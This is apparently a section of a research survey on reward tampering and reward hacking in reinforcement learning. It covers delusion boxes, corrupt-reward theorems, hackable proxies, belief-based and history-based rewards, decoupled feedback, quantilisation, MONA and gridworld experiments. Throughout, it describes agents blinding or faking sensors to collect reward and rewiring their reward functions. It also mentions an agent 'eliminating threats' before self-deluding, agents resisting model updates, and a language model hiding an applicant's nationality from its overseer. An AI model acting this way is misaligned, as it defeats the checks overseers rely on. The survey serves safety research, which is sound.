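Everitt and colleagues point out that an agent has less incentive to tamper with its observations when the reward program shares them, because the agent may need the information later. For example, an agent that fills its view with false diamonds cannot see where it is going. If the two use separate sensors, the agent can corrupt the reward program's observations without affecting its own.

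The block robot illustrates the difference, again with invented numbers. Suppose it makes repeated attempts, with a discount factor of 0.99. Pushing earns 0.59 per attempt, for an expected total of 59. Covering the lens earns 0.90 per attempt, but if the robot also needs that camera to see, it may then fall off the table, which ends all further reward.

| Chance of a fall after each blind attempt | Expected total from covering the shared camera |
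|---|---|
| 0% | 90 |
| 0.5% | 60 |
| 1% | 45 |
| 5% | 15 |

One fall in a hundred attempts is enough to make pushing the better choice. If the reward program has its own camera, the robot can cover that camera, still see, and collect the full reward of 90.

A shared sensor discourages tampering only if the agent cannot fake the part that earns reward without losing the part it needs. The reinforcement-learning agent in Ring and Orseau receives its reward as part of a single stream of observations, but it still uses the delusion box because it can falsify the reward and leave its other observations unchanged. Similarly, a robot that taped a small picture over the part of the camera's view that shows the hole would still see most of the table.

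The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents must give up their view of the real environment to use the box, but they use it anyway because nothing can harm them. Losing that view becomes dangerous once the environment can overwrite their code. Ring and Orseau suggest that the goal-seeking agent might then first find or create a safe place, for example by hiding or eliminating threats, and use the box there. If pursuing its goal in the inner environment is more dangerous than using the box, the agent may prefer the box from the start.

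One advantage of a separate camera is that the designer can put it out of the robot's reach. If the robot's actions can affect the camera's readings only by changing the block's position, the diagram has no path for tampering. This condition is hard to meet, because a robot that cannot touch a camera on the ceiling may still be able to hold something in front of it. Everitt and colleagues also propose remedies that compute the reward from the agent's history or beliefs, which the next section examines.

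### Agents that know their rewards may be false

A designer could instead build an agent that treats the observed reward only as evidence about the true one. Everitt and colleagues analysed such an agent in their 2017 paper on corrupt rewards. A corrupt reward Markov decision process is an ordinary one with an added corruption function, which maps the true reward in each state to the observed one. All rewards lie between 0 and 1. The agent sees the state in full, so only the observed reward can be wrong. It does not know the true reward function or the corruption function in advance, and its regret is measured only in true reward.

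"Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" proves a no-free-lunch theorem for the case where any true reward function may occur with any corruption function. In that case, every policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible policy. The proof pairs each world with another in which a true reward of x becomes 1 − x and the corruption function changes to keep the observed rewards the same. The agent therefore behaves the same way in both worlds. Its true rewards in the two worlds add up to 1 at every step, so a policy that does well in one does badly in the other.

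A house robot can spend each of 100 steps baking cakes or standing in the shower, and it observes a reward of 1 per step for either. In one possible world only baking has any true value, and in the other only standing in the shower does. A robot that always bakes has a regret of 0 in the first world and 100 in the second. A robot that divides its time equally has a regret of 50 in both, and no policy has a lower worst-case regret.

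Everitt and colleagues call this result unsurprising, because unrestricted corruption leaves no connection between the observed and the true reward. They therefore make the problem easier by assuming that some states are guaranteed to be free of corruption and that at most q of the remaining n "risky" states are corrupt. They also assume that the agent can reach every state and stay in any of them, and that at least half of the risky states have a true reward of 1/2 or more.

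Under these assumptions, the paper compares an agent that maximises expected observed reward with one that maximises expected true reward, using a probability distribution over the possible worlds, including which states are corrupt. If at least two states can be corrupt, there are sets of possible worlds in which both agents have a long-run worst-case regret of 1 − 1/n per step, where n is the number of risky states. With 100 risky states, the regret is 0.99 per step, and the maximum possible reward is 1.

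To see how the agent that reasons about corruption can do so badly, suppose the risky states have observed rewards of 1/n, 2/n and so on up to 1. After visiting them all, the agent chooses one to stay in forever, perhaps the one with an observed reward of 1. But the agent would observe the same rewards if that state's true reward were only 1/n and the state with the lowest observed reward had a true reward of 1. The assumptions allow this case because only those two states are corrupt. The agent's true reward is then only 1/n per step.

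More data cannot correct this mistake, because each visit to a state returns the same number. The paper's main remedy, decoupled feedback (discussed in the next section), lets the agent learn about one state's reward while it is in another.

### Why nearly every proxy is hackable

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) asked whether it can ever be safe to maximise a proxy, an imperfect stand-in for the true reward. They call a proxy hackable if switching from some policy to another would raise the proxy reward but lower the true reward, and unhackable otherwise.

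A proxy is unhackable for uninteresting reasons if it is trivial, meaning that it gives every policy the same score, or equivalent, meaning that it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does.

In one of the paper's examples, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is worth 1 point to the robot's owner. The proxy counts only the attic and the bedroom. If each policy is a fixed list of rooms to clean, this proxy is unhackable, because no list has a higher proxy score and a lower true score than another.

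But the proxy becomes hackable if the robot can randomize which rooms it cleans. Cleaning the attic and kitchen scores 1 on the proxy and 2 on the true reward. Always cleaning the attic, and cleaning the bedroom half the time, scores 1.5 on both. Switching from the first policy to the second therefore raises the proxy by 0.5 and lowers the true reward by 0.5.

Skalse and colleagues prove that if the set of policies includes all stochastic ones (those that may choose actions at random), every proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward can be increased in a way that lowers the true reward. A policy's expected return is the sum of how often it takes each action in each state, weighted by the reward for that action. Small changes to a stochastic policy can shift these frequencies in every direction that the environment allows. Unless the proxy and the true reward increase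 in exactly the same direction, some small change raises one and lowers the other.

The result also holds for the set of all policies that are close to optimal for the proxy, and for the set of all nearly deterministic policies. But for a finite set of policies, there is always an unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent, as long as the policies do not all behave alike.

The theorem applies to both state-based and observation-based rewards. A program that reads the exact state of two rooms and ignores the third is hackable. The camera that misreads 5% of pushes is unhackable as long as its error rate never changes, because it still ranks policies by their success rate.

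### How much the worst cases say about practice

Optimizing a hackable proxy may barely reduce task success. Suppose the camera reads "done" in 5% of failed pushes from the left and 6% of failed pushes from the right, and misses 5% of successes from either side. A push from the left that succeeds 60% of the time has an expected reward of 0.5900. A push from the right that succeeds 59.6% of the time has an expected reward of 0.5904, so the less successful push gets the higher reward. Choosing it lowers the success rate by only 0.4 percentage points, while covering the lens lowers it by 60, yet the reward counts as hackable in both cases.

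Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict. They suggest counting only pairs of policies whose true values differ by more than some margin, or considering how likely training is to find each policy. The definition also counts policies that are excellent by the true reward and poor by the proxy. For example, a robot learning to wash dishes might in principle solve climate change instead, but training is very unlikely to find that policy.

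They also stress that a hackable reward does not necessarily lead to hacking. They cite earlier experiments in which researchers wrote imperfect rewards for nine settings and trained agents to maximise them, and hacking occurred in five.

The regret of 1 − 1/n is likewise a worst case. If two of 100 states are corrupt, chosen at random, the state with the highest reading is corrupt only 2% of the time, so the average loss from choosing it is small. But corruption is often more common among high readings. In the shower example, the faulty sensor shows the maximum reward, so an agent searching for high reward is led to it. If two corrupt states and one uncorrupted state all show 1, an agent that picks one of the three at random chooses a corrupt state two times in three. How often false readings are also the highest ones depends on the sensor and on what the agent can do to it, so a designer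 cannot learn this from the theorem.

### Whether trained policies seek reward at all

The agents in the delusion-box and corrupt-reward papers choose actions to maximise an explicit score. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that reinforcement learning need not produce such agents. He is writing about policy-gradient methods that do not use a model of the environment. These methods use reward to adjust the network so that actions that led to high reward become more likely in similar situations. The resulting policy may earn a lot of reward without representing reward or planning to get it.

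Turner gives the example of a person who trains an AI by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever parts of the network led the AI to do so. If the AI later learns what the button does, it could press the button itself, but its training has never reinforced decisions made for the sake of reward. An AI that aims to put rubbish away has a reason to leave the button alone, because pressing it would train the AI to press buttons instead.

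Some learning algorithms provably converge to the policy with the most reward, but Turner argues that these proofs do not carry over to real agents. The proofs require thorough exploration, and an agent that tried every action would soon destroy itself. He accepts that AIXI would seize control of its reward, but AIXI maximises reward by construction, and he knows of no real training process that approaches it in the limit.

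If Turner is right, the delusion-box results poorly predict what trained networks will do. But a policy could still learn to cover the lens without seeking reward. If the robot's arm happens to drift in front of the camera and the attempt scores "done", training makes that movement more likely, just as it does for a good push. Turner recognises the same problem with the button and advises keeping the button away from the AI until the AI can predict what pressing it would do. Everitt and colleagues leave open whether tampering requires advanced causal reasoning.

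More attempts give the arm more chances to fool the sensor by accident. Suppose it accidentally covers the lens once in a thousand attempts. A run of 100 attempts on a physical robot has about a 10% chance of including this at least once, while a run of 100,000 attempts in a simulator with rendered images will include it about a hundred times.

There is also a case for expecting some policies to seek reward. If the reward does not always match performance on the task during training, a policy that correctly predicts the reward and acts to increase it will earn more than one that just does the task. Training would then tend to favour the reward-seeking policy, if the network can represent it and exploration finds it.

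Turner has since given up one of his original arguments. In *2025-era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, he explains that language models already have a concept of reward from their training text, so reinforcement learning could strengthen reward-seeking that is already present. He thinks reward-seeking is more likely than he did in 2022, but still predicts that ordinary training will not produce it spontaneously.

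In his view, what people call reward hacking in language models has almost always meant finding unintended solutions, such as writing the expected test answers into a program. He contrasts this with an experiment in which the AI company Anthropic tried to lead its model Claude, step by step, to modify its own reward function. By his count, Claude did so in 8 of 33,000 trials.

A commenter on the essay doubted that the distinction between finding unintended solutions and seeking reward is natural. Turner notes that different motives can produce identical behaviour, and that no reliable test yet distinguishes those motives. For example, a robot that covers the lens because it predicts a high score may move exactly like one that learned the movement by accident.

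## Theory of rewards computed from histories, beliefs or several viewpoints

The robot can gain reward by covering the lens because the reward program receives only the final picture, which can indicate success whether or not the block is in the hole. Without reading the state, a designer could also give the program the robot's earlier actions and observations, the robot's estimate of where the block is, or reports from other viewpoints. Each of these can remove the incentive to tamper, but under different conditions.

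### Rewarding the whole history

A history-based reward depends on every action and observation so far. Leike and colleagues prove that such a reward can lead an agent to behave as its users want. They define H as the set of all histories in which the agent behaves this way. If H is not empty, there is a function that rewards the agent every few steps if and only if its history belongs to H, and a policy that maximises this reward behaves as the users want.

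In their paper on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues state the condition that some deterministic policy (one that never chooses at random) must do the task reliably. The history records what the agent did after each observation, so a program can compare each action with the one the reliable policy would have taken and stop giving reward at the first difference. With such a reward, the agent in the rocks-and-diamonds grid would be rewarded only for moving one step up, one step to the right and then standing still, and not for collecting false diamonds.

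However, the designer can write this reward only if they already have a policy that does the task, and installing that policy directly would usually be easier. Reinforcement learning is useful when people can recognise a finished task but do not know the best way to finish it. They then need a program that recognises success in histories nobody wrote down in advance. Leike and colleagues list several obstacles. The reward model must have enough capacity to represent the right function, learn it from a practical amount of data and judge new histories correctly. The agent trained on it must also learn the behaviour that the reward favours.

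Cruder history-based rules are easy to write. The block robot could receive a 1 only if the last picture reads "done" and no earlier command moved the arm near the lens. This stops the robot from covering the lens with its arm, but not from throwing a cloth over it, unless the designer also ruled that out. A visual reward model that scores a whole video also uses part of the history, but the video leaves out the commands sent to the arm, so the model would have to detect the covering from the pictures.

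History-based rewards also offer no general protection against an agent that can replace the reward program, because the old program no longer determines the reward once a new one is running.

### Rewarding the agent's belief

Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposed computing the reward from the agent's belief about the world. He was responding to Ring and Orseau's delusion box, which most of their agents use because their scores depend on observations alone. People often judge how things are going without looking. In Hibbard's example, he could not see his dogs as he wrote, but he believed they were resting in the kitchen and judged them reasonably happy. Watching a film would change what he saw but not this judgement, because he knows films are make-believe.

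His agent first learns a model q of its environment from its actions and observations. It then scores a history h by

u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) u(h, z), summed over all z

Here z is a possible history of the model's internal variables, and P(z | h, q) is its probability given everything the agent has done and observed. This is the same kind of average as the belief-based reward R(b, a) discussed earlier, but the agent has to learn the model it uses to form the belief.

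The block robot's reward is the probability it assigns to the block being in the hole. In the earlier calculation, this reward averaged 0.60 for a push with the lens clear (0.97 after a "done" reading and 0.07 otherwise) and was 0 for covering the lens instead.

| Action | Average state-based reward | Average observation-based reward | Average belief-based reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push the block | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
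| Cover the camera | 0 | 0.90 | 0 |

The result depends on whose belief determines the reward. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) models a human judge who forms a belief about the whole course of events from partial observations. A judge who sees only the "done" picture and assumes the lens was clear when the robot pushed would also be 97% sure of success. The robot's belief is a better basis for the reward because the robot knows which commands it sent to its arm.

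A belief-based reward removes the gain from covering the lens, but it does not always give the robot a reason to keep the lens clear. If the robot pushes the block and then covers the lens, its belief stays at 0.60, the same as its average belief after looking. Looking becomes useful when the robot can act on what it sees, for example by pushing again after a failure.

One of Hibbard's two worked examples shows an agent choosing not to falsify its observations. A hidden variable, either true or false, keeps its value for four steps and then takes a new one at random. The agent scores a point whenever its last action matches the variable. If it keeps its true observations, it can predict the variable on three steps out of four and has to guess on the fourth, so its average score is (3 + 0.5)/4 = 0.875. If it replaces them with false ones, it can only guess, and its average score falls to 0.5.

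In the other example, the agent has to infer a variable it never observes directly. At each step the environment has a 1% chance of departing from its usual pattern, so an agent that stopped observing would gradually lose track. Hibbard notes that without such chance events, an agent with an accurate model would no longer value further observations.

A designer can also make looking worthwhile by rewarding the robot only when it is nearly certain of success. Suppose the robot gets 1 if its belief in success is above 0.95 and 0 otherwise. Pushing with the lens clear then earns 0.59 on average, while pushing and then covering the lens earns nothing. Everitt and colleagues similarly suggest that a reward function can encourage the agent to reveal its progress by giving reward only when success is clear.

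### When the belief is wrong or unreadable

Hibbard presents his examples as demonstrations, without a general proof. Everitt and colleagues later worked out what a belief-based reward needs to prevent input tampering.

A program that computes reward from an agent's belief must be able to interpret that belief. In Hibbard's approach, designers have to describe what they want before the agent has learned a model that contains it. A reward for "John Smith is healthy" works only if a program can find the parts of the learned model that represent John Smith and his health. If nothing matches, the agent fails or has to keep learning. In a neural network, the belief may be a long list of unlabeled numbers. If the program misinterprets some of them, the agent may be able to get reward by entering belief states unrelated to success.

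The model must also be accurate about the sensor. Suppose the robot's arm sweeps across the lens without touching the block, and the robot's model cannot tell whether this movement covered the lens or was an ordinary push. The camera still reads "done" 90% of the time. With the invented numbers used so far, the average reward for the movement depends on how likely the model considers a covered lens:

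| Probability the model gives to a covered lens | Average belief-based reward for covering it |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 50% | 0.35 |
| 25% | 0.58 |
| 0% | 0.88 |

Pushing earns 0.60, so even a model that assigns only a 25% probability to the lens being covered is just good enough. But if the model leaves out this possibility completely, the movement earns almost as much as it would with an observation-based reward.

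A robot that plans with the faulty model would not prefer this movement to a push, because it expects 0.60 from both. But Hibbard's argument covers only agents that plan with their model, so a policy trained by trial and error could still learn the movement by accident.

Researchers are working on world models that are harder to fool. *Toward Adversarially Robust World Models* (2026) studies models that compress an image and predict how the compressed version will change after an action. The paper assumes that the agent can recover the true state from any single observation. This assumption can hold for images that disguise the state, but it fails when a covered lens hides the state altogether.

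Even an accurate model may not track progress on the task. Everitt and colleagues point out that a model trained to predict future observations needs to represent progress only if some possible future observation would reveal it. If a block drops into a sealed chute and nothing the robot sees later depends on where it went, the model can stop representing the block without making worse predictions. In the rocks-and-diamonds grid, the agent can clear the false images from its view, so the positions of the real diamonds still matter for predicting what it will see.

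Planning over beliefs does not by itself stop an agent from tampering with its reward. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that an agent that can rewire its reward stream to make every later reward the maximum prefers to do so, whether it plans over beliefs or over histories. To prevent this, Everitt and colleagues combine belief-based rewards with a rule that the agent judges every future plan by its current reward function. Rewiring the function then gains the agent nothing by that standard.

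### What happens when the model changes

A robot that keeps learning will revise its model, and this can change which behavior a belief-based reward reinforces. Suppose the robot stores its belief as two numbers, first the probability that the block is in the hole, then the probability that it is outside. If the block is 90% likely to be in the hole, the belief is (0.9, 0.1). After more training, the network might store the same probabilities in the opposite order, as (0.1, 0.9). A reward program that still reads the first number would then reward the robot for leaving the block outside, although nothing in the workshop has changed.

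Everitt and colleagues call this time-inconsistency, because the agent may later undo what it did earlier. They compare two ways to design an agent whose model may change. In one, the agent takes the change into account and has a reason to prevent it, since its later self would work against its present goal. It might resist an update that would correct a mistake, but it could accept the update if somebody adjusted the reward program to match.

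In the other design, the agent plans as if its current model will choose all its future actions. Everitt and colleagues show that this agent has no reason to influence the model, provided the reward function stays fixed and the model affects the world only through the agent's actions. But the designers may want to retrain the model, and they would have to check that the reward program reads the new version correctly.

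In a related result, Hibbard proved that an agent able to rewrite its own goals will keep its present utility function if the environment has no access to the agent's program and the agent changes itself only for a strict improvement. This prevents the agent from adopting a goal that makes self-deception attractive, but it also preserves any mistake in the original goal.

### Rewards that read thoughts

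Byrnes, in *Reward Function Design*, draws on neuroscience to reach a similar proposal. He calls a reward function "behaviorist" if it depends only on the agent's visible behaviour or on the state of the world. Rewards computed from a camera or from a simulator's block positions are both behaviorist. He objects that the agent can't tell a penalty for lying from a penalty for getting caught, and he expects it to learn to avoid getting caught. In the block example, this objection applies more strongly to the camera, because the simulator always registers whether the block is in the hole.

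A non-behaviorist reward also depends on what the agent is thinking. Byrnes describes someone who sees a large spider and then closes their eyes. If the brain's penalty depended only on a spider being in view, closing the eyes would end it, and the person would learn that an unseen spider is harmless. He proposes that the brain also has learned predictors that take a person's thoughts as input. Thoughts of a nearby spider resemble the experience of seeing one, so they can keep triggering the penalty after the eyes close. A robot with this kind of reward would gain nothing by looking away from a mess it knows about.

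Hibbard's reward program looks up a particular variable in a model and weighs it by its probability, while Byrnes's predictors respond to thoughts more loosely. People can trigger some of these predictors just by imagining things. Byrnes suggests that many people imagine their friends' approval thousands of times a day because it feels good. A robot might similarly learn to imagine a block in the hole.

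Something similar could happen with a belief-based reward. In Hibbard's agent, beliefs follow from evidence by the rules of probability, so wanting the block to be in the hole does not make the agent think it more likely. But if the reward also trains the network that forms the beliefs, training will strengthen optimistic beliefs along with useful actions. Designers could avoid this by training that network only to predict observations. Byrnes offers his ideas as ways of thinking about a kind of AI that nobody has invented yet.

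*Agent-BRACE* (2026) splits a language-model agent into a model that describes its belief in words, with a level of uncertainty, and a policy that acts. Training rewards the belief partly for agreeing with the environment's actual state, so it needs access to that state. It also rewards the belief when the agent eventually succeeds at the task. This second reward is safe because the environment decides what counts as success. If the belief decided, the reward would encourage the model to believe the agent had succeeded even when it hadn't. The policy's reward comes from the environment, so the system tests how well an agent can learn beliefs but doesn't test a reward based on them.

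Balogh (2026), in *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, built small simulated worlds in which a network has its own task but must also avoid harming people. In one of them, somebody may ask for water, which may be clean or poisoned. The harm measure depends on what happens to the person, not on a report of it. The program uses a model of the world to work out how much harm each action would make unavoidable, and a network learns to reproduce these judgements. For example, if the water is poisoned and two steps are left before the deadline, only replacing the water avoids harm. Handing it over poisons someone, and doing anything else first leaves too little time to help.

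Balogh uses a learned measure of harm to veto harmful actions, however much reward they would earn. In one version, training on the network's own reward cannot change the measure. In an experiment with water and speech tasks, networks protected by the veto caused no avoidable harm in 486 episodes. The method's guarantees require a correct model of what follows each action. The water world needs only 27 categories to describe everything relevant to the harm, and a robot's camera images would be much harder to categorize. Because the method uses a veto instead of a belief-based reward, the result supports computing harm from a model but does not show what a policy would learn if its reward were computed from its beliefs.

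### Learning about a state from somewhere else

Decoupled feedback addresses reward corruption without relying on the agent's beliefs. Everitt and colleagues (2017) observe that in ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns a state's reward only while it is in that state. If the state corrupts the reward sensor, the agent receives no evidence that the reading is false. With decoupled feedback, the agent also receives reports about that state's reward while it is in other states.

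Suppose a house robot moves between a kitchen and a hall. Each has a true reward of 0 or 1, and at most one of them corrupts the robot's sensor. The robot reads 0 in the kitchen and 1 in the hall. With ordinary feedback, three possibilities remain:

| True reward in the kitchen | True reward in the hall | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Both readings are correct |
| 0 | 0 | The hall reading is false |
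| 1 | 1 | The kitchen reading is false |

The robot can rule out only the case where the kitchen is worth 1 and the hall is worth 0, since both readings would then be false. With decoupled feedback, the robot receives reports about both rooms whichever room it is in. If the reports in both rooms give 0 for the kitchen and 1 for the hall, these must be the true values, because any other values would mean that both rooms produce false reports.

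The general theorem assumes that at most q states are corrupt. An agent can then learn the true reward of every state if it can observe each one either from a state known to be safe or from more than 2q states, which may include the observed state itself. The agent can rely on a single observation from a safe state; otherwise it takes a majority vote. If two states may be corrupt, five viewpoints are enough, because at least three of them give the correct reward.

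The agent must also be able to reach every state from every other. Under these conditions, it learns the true rewards in a finite expected time. The proof's bound on that time is about 21 billion steps for ten states, four actions and at most five steps on average between any two states. Once the agent has learned the rewards, it can plan as if nothing were corrupt. Its average regret goes to zero in the long run, while the same kind of agent without decoupled feedback could have a regret close to 1.

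Everitt and colleagues use the theorem to compare sources of feedback. Watching an expert tells the agent mainly about states it could soon reach, so there may be too few sound viewpoints to outnumber the corrupt ones. Stories can describe almost any state and are available in many places. A person can also evaluate situations after the robot has returned to a laboratory its designers have made safe. The robot whose sensor short-circuits in the shower would only need to ask somebody in the kitchen about the shower, provided the kitchen is safe.

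### Three cameras and one light switch

The block robot's reward could come from a majority vote of several cameras. If the robot can fool at most one camera, three should be enough. Suppose the reward is 1 if at least two cameras read "done", each camera independently misreads 5% of attempts when its lens is clear, and a covered camera reads "done" 90% of the time.

| What the robot does | Average reward |
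|---|---|
| Pushes the block with all lenses clear | 0.60 |
| Covers one lens | 0.09 |
| Covers two lenses | 0.82 |
| Switches off the light, which makes all three cameras read "done" together 90% of the time | 0.90 |

With the extra cameras, a robot gains nothing by covering a single lens. The cameras give little protection if the robot can reach two of them, and none if it can reach the light switch. A fake block in the hole could also fool all three cameras at once. If the same visual reward model scores all three images, a weakness in that model could make all three scores wrong.

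In the theorem, a corrupt state can distort every report the agent receives in it. Three cameras filming the same moment in a dark room are therefore closer to one corrupt viewpoint than to three independent ones. Everitt and colleagues note that their no-free-lunch theorem still applies if nothing limits the corruption, since all the reports could then be false yet consistent with each other. Moving the camera at random during training, which a later section covers, has the same limitation if a fake block looks convincing from every position.

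The designer can make the viewpoints more independent by separating them in time. The block stays in place after the attempt, so the reward program could wait to compute the reward until the arm has parked and somebody has checked the lens and lights. Waiting would resemble the safe state in the theorem. The robot would gain nothing by blocking the view during the attempt, although a fake block would still be in the hole afterwards.

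*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020) developed a version of the idea for neural networks. In ordinary approval training, the agent takes an action and somebody rates that action, so an action that tampers with the rating receives the altered rating itself. With decoupled approval, the agent draws a second action separately and asks for a rating of that one. If the robot covers the camera and this makes every rating positive, the positive rating goes to the second action, which might be an ordinary push. Covering the camera therefore gains no advantage over pushing.

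The experiments compared decoupled approval with ordinary approval, standard reinforcement learning, and a method that added a penalty from a neural network trained to recognise tampering. The network was trained on labelled examples of agents that did and did not tamper. Decoupled approval doesn't need such examples in advance, but it does need a judge who can rate actions the agent never took. A program did this in the experiments, but on most real tasks a person would have to.

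## Experiments in small simulated worlds whose sensors can be blocked or faked

Researchers have tested several of these ideas in simulated worlds small enough to understand completely. They build a flaw into the reward, train an agent on that reward, and keep a second score that the agent never sees. The difference between the reward and the hidden score measures the exploitation exactly, and the researchers can compare remedies on the same flaw. But because they choose the flaw and how easily an agent can reach it, their results are weak evidence of how often flaws occur in richer environments, or how often agents find them there.

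### A bucket that makes every tomato look watered

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) is an early set of small simulated worlds, each a grid of cells. In one of them, the agent waters tomato plants by walking over them. A watered tomato has a 3% chance of drying out at every step, so the agent has to keep coming back. The reward at each step is the number of tomatoes that look watered, while a separate score, hidden from the agent, counts the tomatoes that really are watered. In one cell the agent can put a bucket over its head, which makes every tomato look watered. Staying there earns the maximum observed reward while the plants dry out.

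The researchers trained two standard algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps each. Both learned to use the bucket instead of watering the plants. The plotted results average 15 of the 20 runs per algorithm, leaving out the five that performed worst. They show the typical outcome but not the share of all runs in which the agent learned to use the bucket.

The task may seem unfair because the agent's observations can't distinguish the bucket from a good solution. A sprinkler that watered every plant at once would be an excellent solution, but the agent would see the same healthy tomatoes as it sees under the bucket. A reward computed from each plant's stored condition would distinguish the two cases. *AI Safety Gridworlds* also notes that training does not correct this kind of fault. An agent that keeps falling into water has a reason to improve because it loses reward, but an agent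 under the bucket has no reason to take it off.

### Picking at random among the good options

Everitt and colleagues' 2017 paper on corrupt rewards includes simulations as well as theorems. The simulated agent moves around a grid of 25 tiles. One, two or four are goal tiles with a true reward of 0.9, and one is a corrupt tile with an observed reward of 1 but a true reward of 0. Empty tiles have a true reward of 0.1. As in the theorems, only the reward is false, so the corrupt tile could stand for a broken sensor or for a bad reward rule.

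Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action in each state, spent almost all its time on the corrupt tile. Across 100 runs of a million steps each, its observed reward averaged 0.92 per step, while its true reward averaged between 0.01 and 0.03.

The remedy was quantilisation, which means choosing at random among good options instead of taking the best one. The agent explores until it has visited every tile, lists those with an observed reward of at least some threshold δ, picks one of them at random and stays there. It cannot tell which tile is corrupt, but if most of the high-reward tiles are sound it will probably pick a sound one. With one goal tile the chance is one half, with two it is two thirds, and with four it is four fifths. Multiplying these by 0.9 gives the last column of this table, which otherwise shows the average true reward in the simulations:

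| Goal tiles | Q-learning | Softmax Q-learning | Quantilising, δ = 0.2 | Quantilising, δ = 0.5 | Quantilising, δ = 0.8 | Expected from equal chances |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.72 |

With two or four goal tiles, the quantilising agent did about as well as it would if it had an equal chance of settling on each goal tile or the corrupt one. With one goal tile it did much worse at the two higher thresholds, and the paper does not explain why. Individual runs also varied widely around the averages. With two goal tiles and δ = 0.5, the standard deviation across runs was 0.42, because each run settles either on a goal tile or on the corrupt one.

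Softmax Q-learning also chooses actions at random, favouring those with higher estimated value, but this helped little. An agent that randomises over actions will keep arriving at a corrupt state if many actions lead there. Quantilisation randomises over destinations, so it counts the corrupt state only once.

Everitt and colleagues also prove a bound. If at most q of N states are corrupt and high-reward states are common, a suitable threshold keeps the long-run regret per step to at most

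1 − (1 − √(q/N))²

If 0.1% of the states are corrupt, the quantilising agent's regret is at most about 0.06, while the agents in the earlier theorem could have a regret close to 1. Quantilisation would help the block robot if there were many more ways to push the block well than to fool the camera.

In most tasks, an agent cannot earn reward by staying in one state, so it would have to choose among whole policies. But a thousand high-scoring policies may all get their reward from the same corrupt state. Everitt and colleagues define a version of the agent that chooses among policies with different sources of reward. This version must first estimate the value of every policy, and they call it unsuitable for practical use.

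### A camera that ends the episode

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) used a four-by-four grid called Camera Dropbox, where an agent should push one of two boxes into a hole. A camera watches the hole along the bottom row and ends the episode when it sees a box go in. The agent receives 1 for every box that enters the hole, whether or not the camera sees it, and loses 0.01 per step. Blocking the camera therefore keeps the episode running so that the agent can collect the reward again, but it does not create a false success.

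The ideal reward, which the agent never sees, gives 1 for the first box and −1 for each later one. In an example with invented step counts, if an agent delivers one box in 10 steps, each reward totals 0.90. If it takes 25 steps to push a box in front of the camera and then deliver both boxes, the observed reward totals 1.75 and the ideal reward −0.25. In this report's terms, the observed reward is state-based with a bad rule, which the agent can exploit only by blocking the camera that serves as a safeguard.

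An ordinary agent learned to block the camera. The paper's remedy, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), changes which rewards count towards an action. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action gets credit for all the rewards that follow it. In MONA it gets credit only for

immediate reward + approval

where the approval is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. Moving a box in front of the camera earns nothing at that moment. It pays only through the second box, and a MONA agent gets no credit for that unless the overseer approves of the move.

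The researchers varied how many future steps the agent took into account, from 1 (MONA) to the full 50 in the episode. With accurate approval, the agent that looked one step ahead delivered a single box as intended, and exploitation became more common as the number of steps grew. Far-sighted agents still blocked the camera despite receiving the same approval. When the researchers added random noise to the approval, the agent had to look further ahead to solve the task, but even with a lot of noise, some settings gave good performance without exploitation.

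These results came from a method that computes values exactly for every state of the grid. Neural networks trained with PPO, a common algorithm, behaved the same way on average over ten trials: those trained with MONA pushed one box, and those trained ordinarily blocked the camera. MONA also worked on a network that always blocked the camera at the start of training. That network unlearned the behaviour in about as many steps as a fresh network needed to learn the intended one. Because it had already found the exploit, MONA's effect must come at least partly from the changed incentives.

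However, the approval in this test was unusually good because the researchers solved the grid for the ideal reward and used the value of each state under that solution. The simulated overseer therefore knew the right behaviour from the start. The source of the approval also matters. In another of the paper's experiments, a language model summarised loan applications and then decided on them. When the approval depended on how a fixed copy of the model decided after reading the summary, the agent learned to hide the applicant's nationality in the tone of its summaries, which raised its score.

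MONA does not prevent exploitation that takes only one step. If a single movement covers the lens and immediately produces a "done" reading, the block robot gets full credit for it. Farquhar and colleagues tested how far ahead an agent can safely look. They replaced the two boxes with four translucent ones, so that blocking the camera took one, two or three boxes. The more boxes it took, the further ahead the agent could look without exploiting the reward. A designer who does not know what the exploit is cannot know how many steps it takes, and has to guess low to be safe. An agent trained with MONA also misses good plans that the overseer would not have thought of.

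### Robots with a source of unearned reward

Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, moved from grids to simulated robots. They took three standard tasks and added a bonus that plays no part in the true reward:

| Robot | Intended task | What triggers the bonus | Size of the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm (Reacher) | Bring the tip of the arm to a target | The tip stays in a small fixed region for 15 steps in a row | 50, once |
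| Legged robot (Ant) | Run forwards | Contact force above 400 at a speed above 3.5 | 10 times the force, so more than 4,000 |
| Running robot (HalfCheetah) | Run forwards | Front tip below −0.23 at a speed above 6 | 1 per millimetre below zero, so more than 230 |

The arm's region represents a hidden button that alters the reward. The legged robot's bonus represents accelerometers that overload when its feet hit the ground hard, making the robot seem to move faster than it does. The running robot's bonus represents an optical speed sensor that overestimates speed when it gets too close to the ground.

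The simulation contains none of these sensors. A program reads the exact forces and positions from the simulator and adds the bonus when the conditions hold, while the agent's own observations stay correct. The legged robot normally earns about one point per unit of speed, so a bonus of 4,000 points corresponds to a speed reading more than a thousand times too high. The tasks therefore test how an agent responds to a large unearned reward in rare states, and are less informative about the small errors of a real speed sensor.

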